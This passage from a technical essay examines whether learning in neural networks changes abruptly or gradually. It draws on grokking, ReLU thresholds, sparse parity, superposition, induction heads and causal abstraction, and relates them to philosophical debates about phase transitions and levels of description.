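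*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) also emphasizes complexity over weight norm, and proposes that the central mechanism of grokking is a transition in the complexity of the network's internal representations.

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a first-order transition as training noise, the amount of data or network width varies. The order parameter measures how strongly a hidden unit's weights align with a useful feature of the task. Before the transition, all units fluctuate around zero alignment. During it, some units cluster around the useful feature while others stay near zero, as droplets coexist with vapour.

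The units don't all switch together because they share the network's remaining error. As some units learn the feature, the error shrinks, and the rest gain less from learning it. The units therefore fall into two distinct groups, those that have learned the feature and those that haven't. In a calculation for modular addition, both groups coexist as the noise level falls from 0.227 to 0.175, and the error falls by 30 percent over that range. The network's output changes continuously as the balance between the groups shifts.

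Rubin and colleagues also tested whether the transition sharpens as networks and datasets grow. They trained 200 networks at each of several scales on a different task, learning a cubic function. The change near a noise level of 0.18 became sharper at larger scales, as it should for a true transition. But their main approximation removes the difference between training and test performance, so the theory explains how a network can acquire a feature abruptly as conditions vary, not why test accuracy lags so far behind training accuracy.

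### Competition without weight decay

Limits on weight norm cannot fully explain the competition between circuits, because some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits. This would fit the observation that grokking slows as weight decay weakens.

Varma and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, where induction heads can compete with knowledge stored in the weights. They cite work by Singh, Chan and colleagues in which a network trained without weight decay first learns to use examples in its context, then comes to rely on what it has memorized. When weight decay is added, the use of context remains strong. Varma and colleagues propose that induction heads are the more efficient circuit when there is enough data. That could explain why weight decay preserves them, but not why memorization replaces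 them without it.

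## Nonlinear activations, and how many thresholds combine

A transformer also has thresholds in its MLP blocks, which often contain thousands of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then applies the ReLU to the total.

### A corner instead of a jump

Suppose a unit's total starts at −1 and rises by 0.01 at each training step. The output is zero for 100 steps and then rises in a straight line, reaching 0.5 at step 150 and 1 at step 200. The slope changes abruptly at step 100, from 0 to 0.01 per step, but the output itself doesn't jump.

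A single ReLU also has no level at which it is fully on. Making an internal switch takes two ReLUs with large weights. If z is the total, then 10·ReLU(z) − 10·ReLU(z − 0.1) rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 0.1, then stays at 1. At the pace above, the rise from 0 to 1 takes ten steps.

The steady rise in this example cannot come from the unit's own training. The slope of a ReLU is zero for negative totals, so a unit whose total is negative on every training example gets no gradient. Weight decay doesn't help if it shrinks the weights and the bias by the same factor, because the total then moves closer to zero without changing sign. The rise has to come from something else, such as a change in the outputs of earlier layers.

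Most units are active on some inputs and silent on others. Suppose the totals for different inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their average rises from −1 as before:

| Step | Output for the average total | Output averaged over all inputs | Inputs that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 2% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.04 | 16% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 150 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 84% |
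| 200 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 98% |

Averaging over inputs smooths the ReLU's corner, because different inputs cross the threshold at different steps. The slope of the averaged output is proportional to the share of inputs that activate the unit. If the gradient from later layers is the same for every input, the gradient on the bias is also proportional to that share, and grows about 43-fold between the first row and the last. So a ReLU can also cause feedback, in which a unit that is active on few examples learns slowly and speeds up as more examples activate it.

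### Sparse parity and the Fourier gap

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration that a network can change steadily inside even when its error falls abruptly. It used sparse parity, the task on which Merrill and colleagues later studied competing subnetworks. Each input is n random bits, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. Finding all but one of the k relevant bits gives no better accuracy than guessing, because the product of any other set of bits matches the label exactly half the time. With 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

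The team trained 15 network designs on problems of up to 30 bits. All of them could learn the task, and nearly all showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. Two results count against the idea that training searches at random until it happens to find the right set. A random search should succeed almost immediately in a few runs, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights, not on the random choice of examples.

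Barak and colleagues found a better explanation in the gradient. Take a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, trained so that its output correlates with the label. Apart from its sign, the gradient on the weight of bit i is the average product of the label, bit i, and a gate that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in this product and cancels, leaving k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 bits. The gate correlates more strongly with the shorter product of bits, and this difference is called the *Fourier gap*.

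When two of 11 bits are relevant, the standard formula for these correlations gives a gradient of 0.123 on the relevant weights and 0.014 on the others. When four of 51 bits are relevant, the values are 0.0011 and 0.00007. These signals are weak, but they add up because they point the same way at every step.

The threshold inside the unit lets gradient descent find the relevant bits here. Without it, the unit would be linear and its gate would always be 1, so both correlations would be exactly zero and there would be no signal.

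To make the progress visible, the team measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance grew gradually while the loss and accuracy were flat, and it behaved differently when the network trained on noise. But gradual growth need not happen at a constant rate. The Fourier gap tended to widen during training, which the team's theory did not explain.

They could calculate the whole course of learning for a simplified network without ReLU units. It splits the bits into k groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. Under gradient flow only the relevant weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weight at time t is 1/(1 − t). For groups of 100 bits, this gives approximately:

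| Time | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 49.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.1% |

The relevant weight more than triples before the error falls by one percentage point. This is partly a threshold effect, because the relevant bit reliably determines the sign of its group's sum only when its weight exceeds the typical total of the other 99 bits, which is about 10. The weights also grow faster over time, as in the earlier model of components that multiply. Barak and colleagues proved that, when k is at least 3, the share of the time spent above 49 percent error approaches 100 percent as the groups get larger. In this example it is about 72 percent.

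The plateau also depends on the network. Two of the 15 designs had 100 or 1,000 units that raised their totals to the power k instead of applying a ReLU. Their error fell from the start, at a roughly constant rate.

### Sharp and continuous changes in superposition

A ReLU can also determine how much a network can store. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a network that compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct the list. Most of the features are zero on any given input, and each has a direction in the compressed space. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

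Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions. When only the first is active, with value 0.8, the compressed number is 0.8, and the outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU sets the second to zero, so both outputs are correct. A linear network would keep the erroneous −0.8. This arrangement fails only when both features are active, because they partly cancel.

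Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often that happens. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both features matter equally. The average squared error is p/3 − p²/4 if the network discards one feature, and p²/3 if it stores both. These are equal at p = 4/7, or about 57 percent. As p falls through this value, the best solution undergoes a first-order transition. Its error changes continuously, but the slope of the error changes abruptly, and the weight on the second feature jumps from 0 to −1.

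Comparing fixed arrangements is bound to produce a jump, so experiments with trained networks matter more. Elhage and colleagues found sharp boundaries there too. In one experiment, they stored five features in two dimensions, and the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, the pentagon deformed smoothly until that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. The best solution then switched to one that dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Because gradient descent often got stuck in the worse arrangement, they could measure the loss of both arrangements on either side of the switch. The two loss curves crossed, which is direct evidence of two separate solutions.

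These transitions appear when comparing networks trained on different data, but Elhage and colleagues also looked at change within a single training run. They calculated each feature's *dimensionality*, the fraction of a dimension devoted to it, which is 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. In the run they illustrate, the dimensionality of some features jumped between such values, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same time. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps of this kind.

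Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared changes in training time with changes in the amount of data. Their network stored six features in two dimensions. A pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has a loss of 0.069 and a local learning coefficient (λ, the measure of complexity from the section on grokking) of 7. A hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048, but a higher λ, 8.5. With few examples, the posterior favours the simpler pentagon. From 100 to 1,000 examples, the hexagon's advantage in fit grows tenfold, while the penalty for its higher λ grows only by half. In samples from the posterior, the hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700 examples.

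Chen and colleagues never saw this change during training. Runs that started near a square stayed for long periods near particular arrangements and moved quickly between them. Some reached a pentagon, but none went on to a hexagon. They suggest that the two arrangements may be too far apart or separated by a barrier. They propose that every sudden change in training has a counterpart in the posterior, but that a change in the posterior need not have one in training.

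A continuous transition appears when the width of the network varies instead. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks represented some features well and gave the rest almost no weight, even though all the features were equivalent. The represented share rose continuously with width until it reached 100 percent at a critical width, where the slope of the curve changed abruptly.

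The critical width comes from a trade-off. Discarding a feature adds a fixed error, while representing it causes interference with other features. This interference decreases as the network gets wider. Guo and colleagues derive a critical width proportional to E·ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. With 10,000 features, doubling E from 50 to 100 would raise the critical width by about 74 percent. Below the critical width, each feature is either almost fully represented or almost absent, but the share of features represented changes continuously with width.

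### Thresholds in series

As with the nested attention heads, a rise can get steeper when one switch feeds another. Take a switch with output 1/(1 + e^(5 − u)), whose input u starts at 0 and grows by 0.01 per step. Now add further switches of the same shape, each receiving ten times the output of the one before:

| Switches in series | Last output reaches 10% | Last output reaches 90% | Length of rise in steps |
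|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 720 | 439 |
| 2 | 406 | 594 | 189 |
| 3 | 462 | 538 | 76 |
| 4 | 485 | 515 | 31 |

Each added switch shortens the rise by a factor of about 2.5 and leaves the midpoint at step 500. That factor is the slope of a switch at its midpoint, 0.25, times ten, the number that multiplies each switch's output before it reaches the next switch. If the output were multiplied by only three, the factor would be 0.75, and each added switch would make the rise less steep. With its midpoint moved to 1.5 to suit the smaller input, the second switch's output would stay between 18 and 82 percent. Adding layers therefore sharpens a rise only if the connections between them are strong enough.

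Connecting ReLU units in series multiplies their slopes, but the output still has corners. If a second unit receives five times the output of the unit in the first example, minus 1, its output stays at zero until step 120 and then rises by 0.05 per step, five times as fast as the first unit's.

### Thresholds side by side

The outputs of many components in a transformer add up, and the shape of their sum depends on when each one switches on. Suppose 100 switches each go from 0 to 1 in a single step. The table gives their total if they all switch at step 5,000, and if one switches every 100 steps:

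| Step | All at step 5,000 | One every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0 | 25 |
| 4,999 | 0 | 49 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 7,500 | 100 | 75 |

The individual switches are identical in both columns. If their timings were normally distributed around step 5,000 with a standard deviation of 100 steps, the total would take about 256 steps to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The total can therefore change smoothly even when its parts don't. A sum like this changes suddenly only if many of its parts change at about the same time or one part is much larger than the rest.

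Induction heads are an example of the sum. In the experiments of *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, all eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. Head 3 emerged first and became the strongest. In the finished network, accuracy was about 98 percent with Head 3 removed, and also with only Head 3 kept. Removing any one of the other heads had almost no effect.

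The researchers conclude that the heads contribute additively, which fits the accuracies if the contributions add up in the logits. If Head 3 gave the right label a lead of 4 logits and the other heads together gave it another 4, removing either contribution would still leave a lead of 4, and accuracy would hardly change. Removing heads one at a time can therefore make a useful head look unnecessary.

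When the researchers trained the network with only one second-layer head active, every head could learn the task, so the sudden drop in loss did not depend on having several heads. Each head had its own plateau and drop, at different times but always later than the full network. The order of these drops did not match the order in which the heads emerged in the full network. Head 1 was the third slowest on its own but the second to emerge in the full network, possibly because Head 3 helped it. The heads also shared inputs, since three first-layer heads attended to the previous token and the connections between the layers were many-to-many. Shared inputs could bring the timings of different heads closer together.

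### Many sudden gains and a smooth loss

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues used scattered thresholds to explain why the overall loss of language models falls smoothly. They propose that a model learns discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called *quanta*, from most to least frequently useful. If the kth quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then the part of the loss that learning can remove is proportional to n^−α once the model has learned n quanta. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta reduces that part to about 40 percent of its previous value.

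They tested this by training one network on 500 sparse parity problems at once, with extra input bits indicating which problem to solve. The frequencies followed the formula with α = 0.4, so the most common problem made up about 35 percent of the examples, the tenth 1.4 percent and the hundredth 0.05 percent. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly. The later drops were harder to see in the average because they affected fewer examples.

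The timing of the drops determines how quickly the average falls. Michaud and colleagues assume that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, so the tenth problem takes about 25 times as long as the first and the hundredth about 630 times. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that this assumption usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training time. It proposes a "Domino model" in which the time to learn the nth skill is proportional to n when the optimizer adapts its step sizes, so the hundredth skill takes only 100 times as long as the first. The paper presents this model as closer to published scaling results in some respects, but not as a full explanation of them.

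The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one size, as it would if a single quantum were responsible. For most tokens, it fell over several sizes, which they attribute to several quanta that each help a little. But a skill that improves gradually would produce the same curve, so the gradual curves fit both explanations. The sudden drops are not decisive either, because seven model sizes are too few to tell a sudden drop from a steep but gradual one.

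## How the verdict depends on the level of description

Sudden changes in parts of a network can add up to a smooth total if they happen at different times, so whether learning looks sudden can depend on whether one measures the parts or the sum. The *level of description* is the set of variables used to describe training, which can range from individual weights to test accuracy. If the verdict changes with the level, there is no definite answer to whether a network reorganized until one specifies the level. This problem arises even for a single attention head.

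### One head, from weights to accuracy

This example uses the head from the section on feedback, with score s on the right position, 0 on N = 999 others, and loss 1 − a, where a is the attention weight on the right position. In this example, the score is the sum of 10,000 weights, each multiplied by 1 or −1, and it starts at 0. Gradient flow on these weights gives the same curve as before if one rescales time. The head adds 10a to the logit of the right token, and the only rival token starts with a lead of 5. The table describes the head at each level and includes the variable y = e⁻ˢ.

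| Time | 0 | 500 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in each weight | 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00023 | 0.00048 | 0.00091 |
| Attention score s | 0 | 0.69 | 2.27 | 4.75 | 9.10 |
| y = e⁻ˢ | 1 | 0.501 | 0.104 | 0.0086 | 0.0001 |
| Attention weight a | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 10.4% | 90% |
| Right token's logit minus the rival's | −4.99 | −4.98 | −4.90 | −3.96 | 3.99 |
| Probability of the right token | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 98% |
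| Most likely token | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

No single weight shows a transition. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02, each changes by less than 5 percent of that over the whole run. The change gets more abrupt further down the table. The attention weight takes 27 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 percent, the probability takes 8, and the most likely token changes instantly, at about t = 1,013. In this model, the last three rows have no effect on training because the loss depends only on a. In a real network, the gradient would pass through the logits and probabilities too.

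### A variable that falls in a straight line

The variable y has a simple meaning. It is the attention weight on any one wrong position divided by the weight on the right one. It starts at 1, since the untrained head treats all positions alike, and changes at the rate

dy/dt = −(1 − a)²/N

While a is small, this is almost exactly −1/N, so y falls in a nearly straight line. Up to t = 1,000, y stays within 0.009 of the line 1 − t/1,000. By then it has completed 99 percent of its fall. The head switches on during the last 1 percent, so on a plot of y the switch appears only as the line leveling off.

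Both descriptions are exact, and since a = 1/(1 + Ny), either curve determines the other. A fixed conversion like this cannot remove a true jump (see the section on true jumps), but this trajectory does not have one.

Thresholded readout is true of this model if one measures y, because 1 − y grows steadily until the switch and the attention weight is a steep function of 1 − y. It seemed false because that judgement was based on the score, which sped up. The definition requires a quantity that grew steadily but doesn't specify which quantities are eligible.

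### Three positions

A deflationist takes this to show that calling a mechanism "new" only reflects a choice of variable. The argument applies well beyond one toy model. If a quantity only ever increases, one can relabel each value with the time at which the quantity reached it, and the relabelled quantity then grows by exactly one unit per unit of time. The relabelling loses no information, so no measurement could show that it was wrong. One can also make steady growth look abrupt. If a quantity rises evenly from 0 to 1, its hundredth power goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in about 2 percent of the time. On this view, the facts are the trajectory and the equation that governs it, and asking whether a mechanism "really" appeared at t = 1,013 adds nothing to them.

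A realist replies that something is a mechanism because of what it does. The philosopher Carl Craver describes a mechanism as parts and activities organized so that together they produce some phenomenon. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism if intervening on the part changes the phenomenon, and intervening on the phenomenon changes the part. The first half of this test is easy to apply to the head. Deleting it lowers the probability of the right token from 0.74 to 0.67 percent at t = 900, and from 98 to 0.67 percent at t = 1,026. At the earlier time the network is not yet copying, so there is nothing for the head to help produce. On this view, the copying mechanism does not exist yet, even if its parts are forming gradually.

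Barez and colleagues report a similar definition by Lubana and colleagues, who count two models as mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same transformations of the input. Replacing the token at the right position would hardly change what the head passes on at t = 900, but would change most of it at t = 1,026. The realist can therefore say that the two networks differ in how they respond to their input, whichever variable one plots.

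A pluralist holds that describing a change as gradual in the components and describing it as abrupt in the whole are equally correct. Barez and colleagues take this view of transitions in loss or accuracy. They say that such a transition need not involve an abrupt change in any one component, and that attribution to components "may find only gradual change without being wrong". Their example is the study that clamped parts of the induction circuit. They attribute the sharp transition in that study to the sum of many heads' gradual contributions.

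Addition alone can't explain the sharpness, though. Relative to its total size, a sum of rising curves is never steeper than the steepest of them, so the sharpness must come from something applied after the sum. Suppose that each of eight heads adds to the right token's logit, that each contribution grows evenly from 0 to 5 logits over 1,000 steps, and that the wrong token starts 20 logits ahead. The probability of the right token rises from 10 to 90 percent in 110 steps, during which each head completes only 11 percent of its growth. Researchers could therefore correctly report either no jump or a steep rise, depending on whether they studied the heads or the probability. The cross-entropy loss in this example falls steadily from the first step, so the sudden drop in the clamping study must also have depended on something else, such as the multiplication between parts of the circuit.

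The pluralist can also point to changes in the opposite direction. Barez and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which the components that carry out an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm persisted. Whether the network appears stable in such a case depends on whether we describe its components or its algorithm.

### Boiling kettles and infinite systems

Philosophers of physics have had a similar argument about phase transitions. Thermodynamics represents the boiling of water as a singularity in the free energy, the quantity from which one can derive the water's other properties. At a singularity, some derivative of the free energy changes discontinuously. Menon and Callender explain in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes* that statistical mechanics cannot produce a singularity for a finite number of particles. It calculates the free energy from the logarithm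 of a sum of exponentials, one for each possible state, and this has no singularities when the sum is finite. Lars Onsager showed in 1944 that a singularity can appear in a model of an infinitely large magnet.

The strict definition therefore implies that water in a kettle never boils. A deflationist who says that smooth growth rules out a new mechanism in a network should, to be consistent, say the same about water in a kettle.

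Robert Batterman's conclusion favours the realist. *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (Batterman, 2004) argues that the infinite limit is not regular at critical points, so the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics fails there. *Idealization and modeling* (Batterman, 2008) argues that some idealizations are indispensable to an explanation. One example is treating a liquid as continuous to explain how droplets break, which he thinks even a complete molecular description cannot replace. If that holds for a transition, the higher level is more than a convenient way of plotting the lower one. But this does little to help the realist with the attention head, because everything about its attention weight follows from a one-line equation for its score. The argument might apply better to a large network, where nobody can derive the behaviour from the weights in this way.

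Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that behaviour can be both emergent and reducible. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with some other class of systems, and takes reduction to mean deduction from a more detailed theory. One can deduce the novel behaviour by letting the size of the system go to infinity. A weaker version of it already occurs at finite size, and he regards that version as the physically real one.

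His example is a magnet made of sites that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The average for a single site is tanh h, where h is the strength of the applied field relative to the temperature. This equals the difference between two softmax weights with scores h and −h, so a one-site magnet responds to its field in the same way that an attention head with two positions responds to its scores. As sites are added, the average changes from down to up over a narrower range of h. The change is smooth at every finite size, but its maximum slope grows without limit.

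Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's criterion that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if the free energy of its infinite counterpart has a singularity. Adding that the system must be large enough, or the change steep enough, makes the criterion vague, but both philosophers accept this because the word "boil" is vague too.

The same reasoning works for the head, although its switch happens over training time and is not a phase transition in the physicist's sense. As N grows, the rise from 10 to 90 percent gets shorter relative to the wait before it. It lasts 28 percent as long as the wait when N is 99, 2.7 percent when N is 999, and 0.03 percent when N is 99,999. In the limit of large N, with time measured in units of N, the attention weight is a step at time 1. The variable y falls in a straight line to zero at time 1 and then stays there, so its graph has a corner, and the score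 goes to infinity as time approaches 1.

All three variables therefore have a singular point at the same moment. Using y changes the singularity from a step to a corner but doesn't remove it, which weakens the deflationary argument. A deflationist could still remove the corner by relabeling each value with its time, but this works only because the new variable is then a clock and contains no information about the head.

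The essay *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* takes a pluralist view, in which both sides are right. The claim of reduction connects a thermodynamic description with a statistical one, while the claim of emergence compares systems of few components with systems of many. Palacios likewise argues that phase transitions are compatible with reduction, even continuous transitions, whose treatment involves two infinite limits. Both kinds of claim hold in the attention model. One can relate two descriptions of the same head by deducing its behaviour from its scores, whatever the context length. One can also compare different heads and find that the switch is abrupt relative to the wait before it in a head with 100,000 positions, but not in a head with 100.

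### What could make one level better than another

Pluralism differs from the deflationary position only if some variables are better than others. The variables in the attention model differ in simplicity, causal role and usefulness for prediction.

The variable y is natural in some respects. It has a meaning apart from its straight line, and the line appears for any large N and any starting score well below the switch. But the straight line depends on the loss. With the loss −ln a, the score s grows at a nearly constant rate until the switch, and y falls exponentially. A researcher who did not know how the loss depended on the attention weight would have no reason to expect a straight line in y rather than in s. The straight line came from solving the equation, and it doesn't show that y is the true variable of learning.

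Simplicity gives no clear preference. The trajectory is simplest in y, but the law of motion is arguably simplest in the attention weight:

da/dt = a²(1 − a)²

This equation does not contain N, the number of positions, which affects only the starting value. But N does appear when the law is written entirely in terms of y.

Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a more precise standard of simplicity. He argues that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, even if it gets some details wrong. "Off until t = 1,013, then on" is such a description of the attention weight. It is wrong by more than 10 percentage points for only 27 of the first 1,026 units of time. A two-state description like this would be poor for the head whose score grew at a constant rate, because it would be wrong by more than 10 points for almost half of the 910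 steps the head took to reach 90 percent. Dennett's standard can therefore be used to reject some claims of a switch, but not to choose between the switch in a and the straight line in y, because both are short and nearly accurate. Dennett allows that people can trade brevity against accuracy differently, and that no further fact settles which description is right.

In terms of causal role, the attention weight is the better variable for describing what the head contributes, because the later layers receive information in proportion to a. In this example, an increase of 0.1 in a always adds 1 logit, whereas a fall of 0.1 in y adds 0.001 logits if y starts at 1 and 9.9 if it starts at 0.1. The score is the better variable for describing what training adjusts, because the gradient acts on the weights that make up the score.

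The realist still has to say how much copying makes a head a copy head. In this model the choice hardly matters, because the new mechanism forms at t = 1,000 with a cutoff of 10 percent and at t = 1,026 with a cutoff of 90 percent. For the score that grows at a constant rate, the same two cutoffs give dates 439 steps apart. It is therefore reasonable to say that the mechanism formed at a particular time in the first head, but in the second the date mostly reflects the cutoff.

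y is much better for prediction than the other two. Suppose a researcher measures the head at t = 200 and t = 400, then extends a straight line through the two values to forecast when the attention weight will reach 50 percent.

| Variable extended | Forecast |
|---|---|
| y | 1,001 |
| Score s | About 4,900 |
| Attention weight a | About 240,000 |
| Actual time | 1,013 |

The forecast from y is sensitive to noise. If each score could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the forecast would range from about 820 to 1,370, which is still far better than the other two. So the deflationist's variable is useful, but it forecasts the switch that matters to the realist, since a researcher who used only y would have no reason to care when it reached zero.

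Each question about this head therefore has a variable that suits it, which supports the pluralist. Requiring the variable to suit the question also rules out some choices, such as relabelling each value with the time at which it occurs. That variable cannot be used to forecast, because constructing it requires knowing the whole trajectory.

### Maps that find an algorithm in any network

In a real network, researchers rarely have a formula like y = e⁻ˢ connecting one level to another, and often have to train a map between them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares studying a network to studying the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact. It proposes a theory of when a simple high-level account is faithful to the details, partly to guard against "just-so" stories about what a model is doing.

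To apply the theory, a researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, and a map meant to locate this variable in the network's activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, uses the map to move the variable's value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of outputs that match the predictions measures how well the algorithm fits. If the fit is good, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm. This is a version of the realist's test, since it identifies a mechanism by the effects of interventions.

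*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The test is therefore uninformative unless one restricts the map. The proof also assumes, among other things, that different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.

They also followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters through training. Its task was to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. The proposed algorithm's intermediate variable recorded the order in which the sentence repeats the two names. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

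| Map | How well the algorithm fitted during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Improved roughly in step with the model's own performance, close to perfect only at the end |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect later in training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Similar to 8 layers, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every step, even with random starting weights |

When the algorithm appears therefore depends on the map. With the linear map, it appears when the network learns the task, but with the eight-layer map, it is present before training begins. A model with random weights cannot do the task, so the eight-layer map's fit to it must come largely from what the map learned in its own training. The flexible maps also fitted the algorithm, though less accurately, to fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

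The choice of map can change where a mechanism seems to be, as well as when it seems to form. In a three-layer network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps found the intermediate variables much better in the first two layers than in the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared.

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that it works on new inputs. The maps they trained did work on held-out examples, but not for every algorithm. In the vector task, an algorithm that only stored the first vector stayed at around 50 percent accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small to find this algorithm.

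Even so, the result is a problem for both the realist and the pluralist. The realist can't rely on interventions alone to say when a mechanism formed, because the outcome depends on the map used to intervene. If maps are unrestricted, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, so the pluralist can't accept every level as equally correct. The variable y avoids this difficulty because its formula is fixed in advance rather than learned from examples. A learned map needs a similar restriction, such as the same limit on its complexity at every snapshot.

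In the Pythia experiment, the variable was at first inaccessible to linear maps and became accessible during training. The experiment also suggests a more gradual description of the same change, because the map needed for a perfect fit became simpler as training went on. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better fit. A claim that a mechanism formed at a certain step is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of map.

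## What the distinction can still pick out

Whether a network reorganized depends partly on the variables used to describe it, but an experiment can settle some narrower questions about the same event, and five are useful here. Does the preferred state jump as systems get larger? Does the internal switch alter the growth that drives it? Does the outcome depend on where training started? Was the structure already there in a weak form? Do the parts together carry information that none carries alone?

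### A jump in the preferred state

A network meets this criterion if its preferred state jumps between separate minima in the limit of a large system. Researchers can test this by measuring the same order parameter in systems of several sizes and checking whether the change keeps getting sharper as size increases. For the copy head, the theory of Lavie and colleagues predicts a jump with softmax and a crossover with linear attention as the amount of data grows.

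*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* applies this kind of test to grokking on modular addition. The system size is the modulus p, and the transformer stays the same. The order parameter compares how much the network's internal representations vary along their five strongest directions with how much they vary along all the others. The researchers trained 50 networks at each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions (the share of all pairs used for training). They then repeated the test with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions.

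The change became sharper as p grew. The researchers also computed the Binder cumulant, which summarizes how the order parameter m varies between runs:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote averages over runs. At a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the first set and 0.42 in the second. The largest variance between runs also fitted a power of p better than the curve expected in a crossover, which levels off. In the second set, the difference in fit corresponds to odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favor of the power of p, but the comparison includes only that one alternative and only six primes.

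This favours a transition over a crossover but doesn't show a jump. For very large p, the lowest value of U extrapolates to −0.67, the value expected if a fifth of the runs had the same nonzero m and the rest had m = 0. Two such groups would indicate a first-order transition, but the individual runs formed a single cluster. The paper leaves the order of the transition unresolved.

Another difficulty is that every network trained for the same 40,000 steps, with 512 examples per step. At a training fraction of 0.4, that is about 2,300 passes through the data for p = 149 but only 325 for p = 397. The paper uses measurements from the end of training, after the order parameter had settled, but a network stuck in a memorizing solution would also look settled. The boundary may therefore partly reflect which networks had enough training time, rather than which solution training favors.

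Even a clear result would describe a family of systems and would not show how quickly any one network learns. The result could also change if something other than p were made larger.

### Feedback from the switch

The second criterion is feedback, which one can test for by holding a component fixed while the others train. To test the softmax's own contribution, one can keep its output but replace its slope with a constant when computing the gradient. In the single-head model with the loss 1 − a, the score would then grow at a constant rate, and the rise would last 93 percent as long as the wait instead of 2.7 percent.

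Attention learning passes the first version of the test, as the clamping experiments showed. Gopalani and Hu also found that the timing of the intervention mattered little. Whether they began multiplying attention to the right positions at step 25, 50 or 75, the network's nearly parallel representations began to separate immediately, and it learned sooner.

In grokking, the generalizing circuit seems to weaken the gradient that maintains memorization. Freezing the generalizing circuit halfway through the plateau would test this directly. If the circuit's growth sets off the removal of memorization, the removal should stall. The simulation by Varma and colleagues can't replace this experiment because feedback is built into it. It makes each circuit's strength the product of two trained numbers, so the gradient on each number depends on the other.

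The criterion is weak because almost every network with several layers has some feedback. Measuring how much the feedback shortens the rise, relative to the wait before it, is more informative than recording whether feedback is present.

### Different outcomes from different starting points

The third criterion is hysteresis. The first-order landscape from the section on true jumps, F = ½rm² − m⁴ + ½m⁶, can produce it. Without noise, a system that starts at m = 0 stays there until r falls to 0, while one that starts in an outer minimum stays there until r rises to 4/3, so between these values the system's state depends on its history.

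The corresponding range for the softmax copy head is narrow, since both minima in the formula used earlier exist only between about 268 and 303 training sequences. Lavie and colleagues do not report training networks from both sides in this range. Even there, a minimum over attention patterns does not necessarily trap gradient descent, which updates weights rather than attention patterns directly.

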